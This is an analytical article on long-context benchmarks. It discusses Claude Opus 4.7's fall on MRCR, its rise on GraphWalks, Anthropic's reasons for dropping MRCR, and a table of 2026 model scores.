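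Anthropic's terms for the model give little support to this explanation. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and Google Cloud lists Opus 4.7 with the full million tokens of input. Anthropic also raised the default effort in Claude Code to a new level, xhigh, which uses more tokens, and increased subscribers' usage limits to compensate. Anthropic could still have changed the model internally, but attention that uses less compute should also have lowered the GraphWalks score at 1,024K tokens, and Opus 4.7 did much better there.

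Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at retrieval in the ATLAS results, which were produced without Anthropic's involvement. This contradicts the view of a few users that the new score was just a more accurate measure of what Opus 4.6 could do all along.

The cause is therefore unknown. A change in training best fits both tests, but outsiders could most easily check whether the model did too little thinking.

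### Anthropic's case against MRCR

Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, responded on X to questions about the result. He called MRCR "a bad eval" and said that Anthropic had been gradually phasing it out but had kept it in the Opus 4.7 card "for scientific honesty". He did not explain why the score had fallen.

Cherny's reasons were that MRCR works by "stacking distractors to trick the model", which is not how people use long contexts, and that Anthropic cares more about applied work than about finding needles. Cherny considered GraphWalks a better signal of applied reasoning, and said Opus 4.7 had done very well on long-context code inside the company. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April, already included GraphWalks and left out MRCR. Cherny said future cards would do the same.

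The timing is a reason for suspicion. Anthropic made MRCR the main evidence for its "qualitative shift" in February and quoted Opus 4.6's score again on 13 March. The Mythos Preview card, published 25 days later, left the test out, and Opus 4.7's low score followed nine days after that. The test had not changed, so if stacked distractors make it a poor guide to real use in April, they did in February too, and the claimed shift was never well supported. The April scores are evidence of a real loss if the February claim was sound.

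Similar passages are also common in real work. A lawyer may need to know what price applied after the fifth of eight amendments to a supply contract, each of which replaced the price clause with nearly the same wording. An engineer reading a log may need the first of several hundred identical error messages. A case file can contain four statements by the same witness about the same evening. Coding agents produce similar passages themselves, because each time an agent edits a file and rereads it, another version enters its context.

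Distractors occur in ordinary long inputs as well as in tests, and material that looks relevant does more harm than material that is obviously irrelevant. In Latent List, a test described by Chroma, a model has to work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a list as padding makes the input longer. Padding made of operations that cancel each other out lowered performance more than padding made of print statements, which don't affect the list.

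However, a model that is bad at counting identical requests may still be good at finding "Amendment No. 5" in a contract, because similar passages in real documents usually have labels. Contract amendments have numbers and dates, log entries have times, and witness statements have headings, so a model can match a label instead of counting. MRCR removes every such clue except order. An agent can also search a log with a script or reopen a file to see its current version.

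Some customer reports in Anthropic's announcement suggest the same. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, said that Opus 4.7 correctly distinguished assignment provisions from change-of-control provisions, which earlier leading models had often confused. Databricks reported that Opus 4.7 made 21% fewer errors than Opus 4.6 on OfficeQA Pro, a test with questions about long office documents. The system card's scores, 57.1% for Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Opus 4.7, would mean 55% fewer errors, and Anthropic revised its chart in May. Another tester said that Opus 4.7 had the most consistent long-context performance of any model in its research benchmark.

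Anthropic selected these testimonials, and none includes the length of the inputs. Harvey's two kinds of clause also differ in meaning, whereas the hard cases in MRCR differ mainly in position. Users' reports have similar limits. Mowshowitz quotes one user who had worked on code with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens in context without trouble. Another said that Opus 4.7 was the first model to consistently understand an unpublished story full of characters who lie to each other. The story was 160 kilobytes, probably about 40,000 tokens, which is much shorter than anything in the 256K bin.

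Cherny's claim for GraphWalks is harder to defend than the criticism of MRCR. GraphWalks has models trace arrows between random strings, which is also unlike the work people do. In ATLAS, neither benchmark predicted how models ranked on long-context code. Anthropic may have better evidence from its internal coding tests, but it has not published them.

Anthropic deserves some credit for plainly reporting the MRCR decline in the Opus 4.7 system card, since it had already dropped the test from one card and could have done so again. But scores on MRCR and GraphWalks moved in opposite directions, so the tests measure different abilities and GraphWalks cannot replace MRCR. By now reporting only GraphWalks, Anthropic makes it harder for customers to notice the next drop of this kind.

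### Scores of later models

The table lists results on both tests for models released in 2026. MRCR v2 scores are match ratios with eight needles, and GraphWalks scores are F1 scores, all as percentages. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 ran at max effort. Sonnet 4.6 ran with 64K thinking on MRCR and at max effort on GraphWalks. A dash means the source in the last column has no comparable score.

| Model | MRCR 256K | MRCR 1M | BFS 256K | BFS 1,024K | Parents 256K | Parents 1,024K | Source |
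|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 | 76.0 | 61.1 | 16.3 | 95.4 | 48.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6 | 65.1 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 97.9 | 74.9 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 76.9 | 40.3 | 93.6 | 56.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 36.6 | – | – | – | – | Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 | OpenAI, quoted by Anthropic |
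| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1 | 25.9 | – | – | – | – | Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 78.5 | – | – | – | – | – | Zou and Tang |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 83.1 | – | – | – | – | – | Zou and Tang |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.2 | – | – | – | – | – | Zou and Tang |

Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May 2026, scored 68.1% on GraphWalks BFS problems at 1,024K tokens, more than four times Opus 4.6's score from sixteen weeks earlier. On parents problems of the same length, it beat GPT-5.5 by about 25 points. However, OpenAI supplied GPT-5.5's scores, and Anthropic does not say in its card whether OpenAI gave credit for correct empty lists. If OpenAI didn't, GPT-5.5 is somewhat better than its scores in the table indicate.

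Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from February, still has the best BFS score at 1,024K in the table. It beat Opus 4.8 by five points, though Opus 4.8 did better on the other three GraphWalks measures. Anthropic's comparison in the Opus 4.8 card includes only Opus models and GPT-5.5, so it does not show Sonnet 4.6's result.

On MRCR, two of the Chinese models scored much higher than Opus 4.7 in the 256K bin. Zou and Tang ran them separately from Anthropic, so small differences mean little, but a gap of about 20 points is probably real. Their results stop at 512K tokens, where none of the three models reached the 76.0% that Opus 4.6 scored on longer prompts.

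Opus 4.8's GraphWalks scores don't show whether it recovered on MRCR, because Opus 4.7 had improved on GraphWalks while collapsing on MRCR. The best clue comes from Context Arena, where Opus 4.8 took second place in June on a different eight-needle test with inputs of up to 128K tokens. That result would be unlikely for a model with a serious general weakness at telling similar passages apart. The ranking doesn't show how Opus 4.8 performs at 256K tokens, where Opus 4.7's weakness was already severe, or at a million.

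The table ends in the middle of 2026, and the leading models have changed since then. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, and later Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Google have also released new generations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model matches Fable 5.1 "on most work", but such general statements are a poor guide to long-context retrieval. Opus 4.7 was better than its predecessor on most work, yet worse at finding one of eight similar passages in a long file.
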